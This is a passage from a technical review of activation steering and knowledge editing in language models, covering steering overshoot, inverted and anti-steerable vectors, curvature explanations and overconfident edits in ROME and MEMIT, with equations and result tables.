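Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, measured this kind of harm in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used seven sets of two-option questions about behaviors such as refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), and counted the option that shows the behavior as correct. One of their four methods is the difference of means, here between right and wrong answers. They prove that this difference is the best single vector for moving each wrong answer's activation $h_-$ to the matching right one $h_+$, because it minimizes

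$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$$

Nothing in this objective depends on what happens when the vector is added to $h_+$.

The mean-difference vector gave the best overall results on all seven sets. But in every set, it lowered the probability of the right answer on questions where the unsteered model already favored that answer, by 7 to 53 percentage points. For corrigibility the drop was 44 points, but the average probability of the right answer across all questions hid this loss because large gains on the other questions brought it to 86%.

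Vectors from a trained classifier did worse overall but raised the right answer's probability on these same questions in all seven sets, by 1 to 12 points. On corrigibility, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. This suggests that the size of the shift caused much of the harm. Confirming this would require shortening the mean-difference vector to match the classifier's, which Im and Li do not report doing.

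### Telling reversal from incoherence

A behavior can also seem to disappear at high steering strength because the model no longer writes sensible text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored each answer for expression of the behavior, coherence and relevance to the question. For most behaviors, expression rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

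This curve does not necessarily contradict the S-shape that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, because the two teams scored different things. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' eleven-model test, the judge counted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak's judge scored how well a whole response matched a description of the trait. A response that repeated "happy" a hundred times would count under the first method but could score poorly under the second. Because trait expression and coherence fell together at high strengths, the inverted U does not show that strong steering suppresses a trait in otherwise normal text.

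Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured coherence at every steering strength, both in chat and when the model acted as a tool-using agent. One vector meant to induce a behavior in OLMo-2-7B had an effect of 0.995 at strength 30 and −0.005 at strength 43. Only 23% of the agent's outputs were coherent at strength 30, and 1% at strength 43. The analysis excluded incoherent outputs, so the apparent reversal was based on almost no usable text.

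The collapse also distorted a comparison between the agent and chat based on curves fitted to the same data. From these curves, Pinto estimated that the strength needed to produce half the full effect was 20.4 units higher for the agent than for chat. But the measured effects first crossed the halfway level at a strength 3.6 units lower for the agent. Pinto excluded the case. In nine of the ten curves from the cases that passed the checks, the halfway point was clearly below the strength at which coherence had fallen by half, so those results describe behavior in readable text.

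To show a real reversal, a researcher would have to find that the behavior falls below its unsteered level in text that remains coherent, with enough coherent answers at each strength to measure it. Researchers must also test strengths where the model will be used, because a strength chosen in chat can be too high for one agent and too low for another. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B reached half its full effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, although this difference was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths.

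### Feedback control across layers

Some methods adjust the steering as the activation passes through the layers. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that corrects a system according to its current error, its accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. The error $r_k$ at layer $k$ is the average activation on texts with the desired property minus the average on the texts being steered. The steering vector at that layer is

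$$u_k = a\,r_k + b\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + c\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

where the researcher chooses the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. Ordinary steering uses only the first, proportional term. Nguyen and colleagues show that it leaves a permanent error if the layers keep adding to the gap. In an invented one-dimensional case, the error starts at 1, and each layer first removes half of it and then adds 0.2. The error settles at 0.4, not at zero. Subtracting a further tenth of the accumulated past error at each layer brings it to zero in the end, but only after it has overshot to about −0.09. The third, derivative term is meant to damp this overshoot.

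The team plotted the error across the layers of a randomly initialized 150-layer model and of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Proportional steering left an offset. Adding a term for the accumulated error removed the offset but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. This overshoot is in an internal error, not in the model's behavior, and it appears only when the controller includes the accumulated error, so it is weak evidence that PID Steering would correct an ordinary steering vector that is too strong.

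The team also tried to make two models less toxic. A classifier flagged 5.80% of Llama3-8B's outputs as toxic without steering, 1.21% with a proportional method that also works layer by layer, and 0.72% with PID Steering. The figures for Gemma2-2B were 4.17%, 0.68% and 0.51%. The reported margins of the two steering methods overlap in both models. Since toxicity cannot fall below zero, these tests also give little information about overshoot.

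### Separating angle from length

Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes both its direction and its norm. Suppose $v$ has norm 1 and is at right angles to an activation of norm 10. Setting $\alpha = 9.8$ raises the activation's cosine with $v$ to 0.7 and its norm to 14. If the activation's norm were 20, the same $\alpha$ would raise the cosine to only 0.44. So one value of $\alpha$ can be strong for one token and moderate for another.

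Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, varied the direction and length of activations separately in seven models. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers that used only direction did almost as well as those that used the full activation, while those that used only length performed near chance. They then rotated every activation to have a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the steering vector and multiplied its original length by $\beta$. At $\gamma = 0.7$, raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the values of $\beta$.

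Some earlier methods deliberately keep the length fixed, which this result suggests is a mistake when steering is strong. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. That explanation is doubtful because the next component normalizes the activation first, so its input is nearly the same for any $\beta$. A more likely reason is that whatever later layers add to a longer activation has less relative weight. If their responses to the unusual direction are partly disruptive, lengthening the activation would weaken the disruption.

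### Setting the strength for each input

A token peaks at different strengths in different contexts, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to choose the strength separately for each prompt. In the three-token example, a good rule would use a strength of 1 on neutral text and 0 on joyful text. Such a rule would also avoid much of the harm that Im and Li measured, if it could detect which inputs already show the behavior.

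Aparin and Gaintseva tested a version that sets $\alpha$ for each token to reach a chosen cosine and lets the length change. It combined strong control with low perplexity. At high $\gamma$, it was much more fluent than a method that reached the same cosine at the original length. However, this comparison isolates the benefit of the added length and doesn't show whether setting a separate strength for each token helps.

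*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that as the strength of uniform steering rose in Qwen3.6-27B, activations moved further from their original values and coherence declined. Two alternative methods kept the size of the shift comparatively flat.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search for a single fixed steering strength. The researcher first finds the strength at which the output degenerates, then picks the lower strength that makes the output express the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. This avoids degenerate output, but a single strength can still overshoot on some prompts and fall short on others.

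### Models that correct themselves while steered

A steered model sometimes abandons the steered topic partway through its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them toward unrelated concepts found by sparse autoencoders. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, even though the steering was still on. A judge scored the answer 0 out of 100 before the correction and 75 after it.

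Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and this improved the answer in about half of them, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1% of answers. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

McKenzie and colleagues found that successful corrections were most common when steering was slightly weaker than the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering produced repetitive text from which the model rarely recovered.

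To find out what triggers a restart, the team gave the same model, unsteered, off-topic openings from steered answers. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction, so the model doesn't need to detect the change to its activations.

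What happens after a restart is harder to explain. The team compared three kinds of text under steering and scored only the continuation:

| Text scored | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Steered text after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic context explains about half of the improvement. The rest might arise because the words of the correction are especially helpful context, or because internal mechanisms counteract the steering. Zeroing 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce successful corrections. This shows that the features contribute to restarts, but not that they detect steering.

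Self-correction and self-repair both weaken an intervention's effect, but on different timescales. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. In self-correction, the model writes the wrong words, then reads them back as input when it produces later tokens. McKenzie and colleagues draw the same contrast with the Hydra effect. Their experiments can't rule out some compensation within each pass as well, because their measure counts only corrections that the model puts into words.

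Explicit self-corrections of this kind are too rare to explain the inverted U that Bas and Novak found in Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version of that model corrected itself in less than 1% of answers.

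## Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Lowering the strength does not help if a steering vector weakens the behavior even at low strengths. Some vectors strengthen a behavior on average but weaken it on many individual inputs. Researchers call these inputs anti-steerable. Other vectors, called inverted steering vectors, weaken the behavior on average, even though they point from examples without the behavior toward examples with it.

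### Why separation seemed to settle the sign

Most of the vectors in this section come from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the usual way to build a difference of means. As Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe it, the researcher starts with questions that have two possible answers, only one of which shows the behavior. For each question $x_i$, the researcher appends the answer that shows the behavior, $y_i^+$, then the other answer, $y_i^-$, and records the activation $a$ at the answer token. The steering vector is the average difference:

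$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Researchers often check how well the vector separates the two kinds of example. They score each activation by its dot product with $v$ and calculate the AUC (or AUROC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Examples with the behavior score higher on average by $\|v\|^2$, which is never negative. Adding $\alpha v$ raises any activation's score by $\alpha\|v\|^2$, so positive steering always moves the activation toward the examples with the behavior. Researchers therefore expected it to make the behavior more likely.

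But the behavior depends on how later layers respond. Let $w_i$ be the gradient of the behavior's score on input $i$ with respect to the steered activation. A small step changes that score by about

$$\alpha\, w_i^\top v$$

Input $i$ is anti-steerable if $w_i^\top v$ is negative, and the vector $v$ is inverted if the average of this product over inputs is negative. The AUC uses only the activations and $v$, so even a perfect AUC does not determine the sign of the product or its average.

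A steering vector taken from a probe, or trained classifier, can push the wrong way even in a simple network. Suppose one coordinate equals $c + n$ and another equals $n$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $c$ exactly, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector. If later layers compute the output as half the first coordinate plus the second, a step along (1, −1) changes the output by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), and a step along it changes the output by +0.5.

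Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best directions for detection and steering in three instruction-tuned models. They tested a series of directions between a probe that corrects for variation within each class and the plain difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was always closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was.

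This is a reason to steer with the difference of means, but it doesn't guarantee the sign. If a vector covers everything that later layers take as input, moving from the average negative state to the average positive one should usually move the output in the same direction. A single attention head supplies only part of that input, so its output can separate the examples perfectly and still make the correct answer less likely, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Even a vector for the whole residual stream can have the wrong sign, because CAA records activations at the answer token but adds the vector before the model has answered.

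### Inputs on which a working vector backfires

Tan and colleagues tested two early chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets. They steered the models on each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the two answers. The slope is the question's steerability, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable. In many datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. In some datasets, such as one on preferring immediate rewards, the slopes formed two clusters, so the average described few questions well.

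The format of the answers was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether the answer showing the behavior was labeled A or B, and in some datasets whether it was "Yes" or "No". The vectors still worked better when that answer had a particular label. The model was easier to steer toward B on one corrigibility dataset and toward A on a self-awareness dataset.

Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference for a behavior, but also shifts the logit difference by 1 toward the letter B. The logit difference then rises by 1.5 on questions where B shows the behavior and falls by 0.5 on questions where A does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average effect is +0.5, but half of the questions are anti-steerable. Reversing the vector would make the average effect −0.5, and steering would then work only on the questions where it failed before.

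Correcting the model's ordinary preference for one letter does not remove this bias, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. The label explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others. Datasets that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that much of the problem comes from the datasets rather than from one particular model.

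### Agreement and separation as predictors

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict how often steering backfires. He used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 training pairs for each vector. He counted a test question as anti-steerable if adding the vector once lowered its logit difference. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

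He found two predictors. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between $v$ and the differences for single pairs. The other is how far apart the two classes lie along $v$, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the means of the two classes along $v$, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If the means are 4 apart, $d'$ is 4 when both standard deviations are 1, and the classes hardly overlap; it falls to 1 when both standard deviations are 4, and the classes overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement and higher $d'$ had larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

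Vector length could explain part of the link with effect size. When differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel in the average, so the vector is shorter and the same multiplier gives a weaker push. But shortening a vector does not change the sign of a small effect, so length alone does not easily explain why steering backfires on more questions.

The answer-label bias and low agreement could also be the same problem. If a pair's difference depends strongly on whether the right answer is A or B, the differences will agree less. Braun's comparison of training prompts is some evidence that their wording is not the main cause of anti-steerability. He trained vectors on seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and an appended answer. Some vectors for the same behavior were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.07, yet for every prompt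 type, between 29% and 43% of test questions were anti-steerable. But all of the test questions were multiple choice, so cues in the test format could still be responsible.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, acknowledges that they cover only one model and only multiple-choice questions. The experiments support treating low separation as a warning that a vector may be unreliable, but they don't show that a vector with high separation steers in the intended direction.

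### Vectors that backfire on average

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that separate examples very well but push the wrong way on average. They steered one attention head at a time in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts in each model, for 15 model-concept pairs: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness.

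They define an inverted steering vector by three properties. It must separate the examples well, with examples of the concept scoring higher. The concept's average score must tend to fall as the strength $\alpha$ rises from negative to positive. And the effect must be large enough, where the size of the effect is

$$\max_{\alpha \le 0}\bar m(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha \ge 0}\bar m(\alpha)$$

and $\bar m(\alpha)$ is the concept's average score at strength $\alpha$. If negative steering raises the score to 0.75 at its highest and positive steering lowers it to 0.25 at its lowest, the effect is 0.5. Both ranges include $\alpha = 0$, so this number is never negative, even for a vector that works normally. The downward trend is therefore essential to the definition. It also excludes many of the peaked response curves that strong steering produces.

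The team considered only strengths at which the model still gave valid answers and chose no single letter more than 80% of the time. For each of the 15 pairs, they selected heads with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness) and a rank correlation between strength and score of −0.5 or lower. They kept the three heads with the largest inverted effects for each pair and retested the resulting 45 vectors on separate test questions. One head in Qwen separated wealth-seeking answers from the others with an AUC of 0.97. Its rank correlation was −1, so every increase in strength lowered the wealth-seeking score.

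These results show that inverted vectors exist in all 15 pairs, but not how common they are, because the team chose the 45 vectors by taking the three strongest cases from each pair. A vector is also defined as inverted by its average effect over questions, so it may not backfire on most of them. A few large reversals could outweigh many small effects in the intended direction. Reporting the share of anti-steerable questions for each of the 45 vectors would show which ones backfire on most questions.

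Torop and colleagues' results conflict with the idea that good separation ensures reliable steering, but they are consistent with Braun's measurements. Braun compared whole residual-stream vectors across datasets, while Torop and colleagues searched many single heads for exceptions. A correlation across 36 vectors can hold despite such exceptions, particularly in heads whose output opposes the rest of the model.

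A vector for the whole residual stream can backfire too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared questions about real entities with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", in Gemma 2-2B-it. The difference between the two groups' mean activations separated them with an AUC of 1.000, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues attribute this to the model's output mapping, in which copying the entity's name outweighs the signal that the entity is unknown.

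This example is weaker evidence for inversion than the wealth-seeking head, because the vector separates kinds of questions rather than kinds of responses. The unsteered model already invented answers to about 70% of the questions about fake entities, so moving an activation toward the average for such questions does not necessarily move it toward refusing.

Failing to control a behavior is also different from reversing it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering seven models along directions that detect hallucinations corrected none of their factual errors at any of six strengths. This is evidence that steering lacked the intended effect, but it does not establish that steering had the opposite effect.

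### Predicting the sign from later heads

Generating and scoring text for every head is expensive, so Torop and colleagues looked for a quicker way to identify inverted vectors. They steer one head and measure how later heads respond to the same questions before the model writes any answer. Let $h_\alpha(q)$ be a later head's output on question $q$ when the earlier head is steered at strength $\alpha$, and let $u$ be the later head's own difference of means for the concept. The response is

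$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\left[(h_\alpha(q) - h_0(q))^\top u\right]}{\mathrm{SD}_q\left[h_0(q)^\top u\right]}$$

The numerator is how far the later head moves, on average, toward its examples of the concept, and the denominator is how much it usually varies between questions. The researchers fit a line to $\kappa_\alpha$ across strengths and average its slope over all later heads that separate the concept well to get the score. In a hypothetical case where a strength of 10 moves the later heads by −0.5 standard deviations on average and the response is linear, the score is −0.05, which predicts an inverted vector.

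This downstream response score had an AUC of 0.91 on the 45 inverted vectors and 45 regular ones chosen in the same way. Its sign alone correctly classified 81% of them. The AUC rose to 0.99 when the researchers kept only the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects. On ordinary heads, many of which have weak or irregular effects, the score could perform worse than on either set.

They then used the score to correct inference-time intervention (ITI), which picks the heads that best separate the concept and steers them all with the same sign. The corrected version reverses the sign for heads with a negative response score. The researchers tried to promote and to suppress each concept in each model, 30 experiments in all, and used a language model to judge the generated text. The correction improved results in 27 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all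 in Qwen.

Without steering, Gemma scored 0.71 out of 1 for truthfulness. With ordinary ITI, the score stayed at 0.71 when the aim was to promote truthfulness and rose to 0.75 when the aim was to suppress it. With the sign corrections, the score rose to 0.82 when the aim was to promote truthfulness and fell to 0.65 when the aim was to suppress it. The researchers searched separately for the best strength and number of heads for each version. The best strength they found for promoting truthfulness was only 0.25 for ordinary ITI but 8 for the corrected version, as one would expect if some heads had been counteracting others.

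The improvements are better evidence for the score than its AUC on the selected vectors, because they came from ITI's own choice of heads and from freely written answers. But they don't explain why the vectors are inverted. Torop and colleagues call the response of later heads a "diagnostic correlate" of the inversion, not its cause. The later heads might counteract the concept themselves, or they might only reflect an effect that reaches the output by another route.

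### The curvature account

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, propose that steering backfires because part of the vector lies along directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. They measure this with the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector:

$$H = \nabla_v^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\ln p(y \mid x;\, \alpha v)\right]$$

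Here $y$ is a token that signals the desired behavior when it comes first in the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Large eigenvalues of $H$, positive or negative, identify sharp directions, along which the loss curves steeply. Eigenvalues near zero identify flat directions. The matrix splits into two parts:

$$H = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + C\right]$$

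The matrix $J$ gives the change in each logit for a small change in the activation, $p$ is the vector of token probabilities, and $C$ comes from curvature in the later layers. The term containing $J$ is never negative in any direction and usually dominates. Azizi and colleagues argue that $J$ varies erratically between inputs, so pushing along a sharp direction has erratic effects on behavior.

The researchers estimated the 15 sharpest directions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for four behaviors and at three layers per model, giving 36 conditions. These directions held only about 1% to 5% of the CAA vector's squared length. The researchers took the part of the vector that lies in these directions, scaled it up to the vector's full length, and steered with it. In every condition, the unwanted first token was more likely than the desired one in 53% to 100% of the tests, which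 they describe as a reversal.

They also subtracted the sharp part from the original vector, which barely changes its direction (cosine above 0.974). In generated text, the resulting vector beat standard CAA in all 25 conditions, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the refusal experiments, standard CAA reduced refusals below the unsteered rate in two of the three models, and removing the sharp part mostly raised refusals above that rate.

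### What the curvature results establish

The 36 reversals are ambiguous because the test does not compare the steered model with the unsteered one. Suppose the unsteered model gives the desired token a probability of 0.10 and the unwanted one 0.40, and steering changes these to 0.25 and 0.30. Steering has helped, but the test counts this as a failure because the unwanted token is still more likely. A vector with no effect would also fail on every input where the unwanted token was already more likely before steering.

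Random directions failed this test on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so 50% is not a suitable baseline. Only 17 of the 36 failure rates for sharp directions were above 86%. Even at their best layers, flat directions failed on more than half of inputs in 4 of 12 combinations of model and behavior. The sharp directions look clearly harmful in some conditions, including several where they failed on all or nearly all inputs, but the results do not establish a reversal in all 36 conditions.

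Curvature also can't determine the sign of a small effect. A direction $e$ and its opposite $-e$ have the same curvature, since $(-e)^\top H(-e) = e^\top H e$. For a step of size $s$ along $e$, the change in loss is approximately

$$s\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\lambda$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss along $e$ and $\lambda$ is its curvature. The slope determines which way a small step moves the behavior. Curvature matters more as the step grows. With invented values of $g = -0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, measured at the unsteered state, the results are:

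| Step $s$ | Effect of the slope | Effect of the curvature | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | +0.005 | −0.015 (the desired token becomes more likely) |
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 (less likely) |
| −1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 (less likely) |

A sharp part with 1% of the vector's squared length has a tenth of its length. Scaling it up to full length makes it ten times longer, which corresponds to moving from the first row to the second. A reversal at full length therefore doesn't show that the sharp part pushed the wrong way at its original size.

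Some of these objections do not apply to the results on generated text, which cover whole responses and so do not depend on the first token. The scaled-up sharp part also reversed behavior in 9 of 9 sentiment conditions and 9 of 10 sycophancy conditions. The 25 improvements came from comparing the original vector, at its own length, with a version that lacks the sharp part.

Those improvements could still come from less disruptive steering rather than a corrected sign. The team compared the vectors at the same multiplier, either 3 or 5. In Llama, removing the sharp part cut the divergence between the steered and unsteered models' token probabilities by a factor of three to four. Lowering the strength of standard CAA might therefore have helped too. Matching the vectors by their side effects instead of by multiplier, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would separate the two explanations.

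Azizi and colleagues describe the sharp directions as noise that disrupts control whichever sign the researcher uses. This description fits the mathematics better than the idea that sharp directions systematically oppose the intended behavior. It also agrees better with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, in which Billa (2026) measured how strongly later layers amplify small random changes. In Gemma-2-2B, steering tended to have almost no effect at the layers with the greatest amplification. Billa also found that steering worked best at layers where the logit lens already gave the right answer. A probe classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing.

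### Where the explanations disagree

The four explanations could each be right about different vectors, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cues | Reversals follow a cue such as the answer letter, and flipping the vector mainly changes which inputs backfire | Answer labels explain much of the variation in some datasets and little in others |
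| Poor separation | Fewer inputs backfire as the examples separate better along the vector | This holds across 36 datasets in one model, but some heads with excellent separation are inverted on average |
| Downstream opposition | Later components move against the concept, and blocking their response weakens or removes the reversal | Later heads do move against the concept, but nobody has shown that this causes the reversal |
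| Curvature | Large steps in either direction can harm the behavior, even where a small step helps | Removing sharp directions improves generated text, but the cause of the improvement is uncertain |

Curvature alone does not easily explain the Qwen wealth-seeking head, whose score fell steadily from the most negative strength to the most positive. Curvature bends both ends of the response the same way, so by itself it would produce a peak or a valley around zero. A steady fall requires a slope with the wrong sign. Curvature remains a plausible explanation for vectors that work at low strength and fail at high strength.

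Results from flipping signs seem to conflict. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for selected attention heads, which helped in 27 of 30 experiments. Azizi and colleagues flipped whole CAA vectors that they had classified as inverted, and the flipped vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 sycophancy conditions. One possible reason is that a residual-stream vector combines contributions from many heads, so flipping all of it corrects some contributions but reverses others that were already right. Another is that some of these vectors were misclassified as inverted, because the classification relied on the same comparison of token probabilities without an unsteered baseline.

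To test directly for downstream opposition, one could steer an inverted head while holding all later heads and MLPs at their unsteered outputs. If the effect then had the intended sign, later components would be causing the reversal. Counterweights could do this if their effect were larger than the signal they oppose. If the effect stayed negative, the head's own output would be lowering the score, as a negative name mover's does, and later heads' responses would at most contribute to the reversal.

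## Knowledge edits that go too far or backfire

A knowledge edit is permanent, unlike steering, so its errors persist. Many edits make the model far more confident in the new fact than in facts it learned in training. Others make it give the new answer to different questions, even when the correct answer is the opposite. Unlearning methods, which change weights to remove knowledge, can also overshoot, leaving a model worse at a topic than one never trained on it.

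### Finding a target vector, then changing the weights

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME and MEMIT, the best-known "locate-then-edit" methods, in 2022. Both treat the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a lookup table. The input at the subject's last token, called the key $k$, identifies the subject, and the output, the value $v = Wk$, carries what the model associates with that subject. ROME edits this matrix in one layer, and MEMIT in several neighboring layers.

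Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe these methods as a two-step form of fine-tuning. Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore":

1. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a vector $\delta$ that makes "Singapore" more likely when added to the value at "Malaysia". The target is $v^* = v + \delta$.
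2. The researcher changes $W$ so that it outputs $v^*$ for this key and nearly the same values as before for other keys.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write the first step as

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\tilde\delta}\; -\ln P\big(o^* \mid p;\; v + \tilde\delta\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ the new answer. Overshoot enters here. Like the usual DAS objective, this loss keeps falling until the probability of the answer reaches 1, and it makes no reference to how confident the model is in ordinary facts.

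The second step has an exact solution and needs no gradient descent. MEMIT chooses the new matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_i \|\hat W k_i - W k_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|\hat W k_j - v_j^*\|^2$$

where the first sum covers keys to preserve and the second covers the edits. MEMIT can therefore fall short of the target vector to protect other facts, whereas ROME has to hit it exactly.

Common measures of success don't discourage overshoot. One of them, the rewrite score, divides the gain in the new answer's probability by the largest possible gain:

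$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

One common measure scores an edit by the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0% to 49%, about that of an ordinary fact in Llama3-8B, scores 0.49, and an edit that raises it to 100% scores 1. Another common measure checks only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one, so both edits pass.

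### How confident edited models become

Gupta and colleagues compared the probability of edited facts with the probability the unedited model gives to correct answers. They tested MEMIT, EMMET (a version of ROME that can edit many facts at once) and AlphaEdit (a version of MEMIT that restricts the weight change to protect other knowledge). They also tried stopping the first step early, once the new answer was the most likely token in every context used for the optimization. Each pair in the table gives the figure for full optimization first, then the figure for early stopping.

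| Model | Unedited facts | EMMET | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 39% | 98%, 47% | 98%, 39% | 65%, 14% |
| Llama2-7B | 52% | 92%, 59% | 84%, 37% | 75%, 41% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | 99%, 61% | 75%, 33% | 77%, 41% |

The paper's text reports 98–99% confidence in edited facts for EMMET and AlphaEdit, but its table shows averages as low as 75% for AlphaEdit. With full optimization, every average is still well above the model's confidence in unedited facts. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks if the unedited averages include facts the models had barely learned.

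Early stopping removes most of the excess confidence but isn't designed to bring it to a normal level. EMMET still overshoots, and MEMIT falls short in all three models. MEMIT probably falls short because its second step weakens the target vector, which matters more when the first step has made the new answer only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

To test how early stopping affects later edits, the team made 10,000 edits in batches of 100, then checked them all. With AlphaEdit in Llama2-7B, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 61% of facts without early stopping and 84% with it. In Llama3-8B, early stopping raised MEMIT's rate from 50% to 66%. All three methods improved in both Llama models, but MEMIT's rate in GPT2-XL fell from 94% to 91%. Early stopping had cut the average confidence in that model to 14%.

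For AlphaEdit and MEMIT, early stopping also delayed the loss of general ability, as measured on six language tasks. It made little difference for EMMET, even though EMMET's edits were the most overconfident, so overconfidence is probably not the main reason that repeated editing damages a model.

Growth in the edited matrices seems to matter more. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, the norms of these matrices had grown more than tenfold, and the five edited layers accounted for about 85% of the summed norm of everything written to the residual stream. As with very strong steering, this reduced the relative influence of the other components. In Llama3-8B, early stopping alone raised MEMIT's success from 50% to 66%, while penalizing large weight changes raised it to 86%. Using both raised it to 89% and largely preserved general ability.

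### The edited answer to a different question

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) coined the term "editing overfit" in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* for cases where an edited model gives the new answer to questions it doesn't fit. In their example, they edit a model to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, then ask it which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The edit changes the right answer from Harvard to Reed College, which Jobs attended, but the model answers "Steve Jobs".

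The table shows GPT-J's probabilities averaged over a set of such multi-hop questions, which require combining the edited fact with another one. GPT-J is a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021.

| Answer | Example | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited answer | Steve Jobs | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% |
| Correct after the edit | Reed College | 5.20% | 17.96% | 18.49% |
| Correct before the edit | Harvard | 12.61% | 3.65% | 5.82% |

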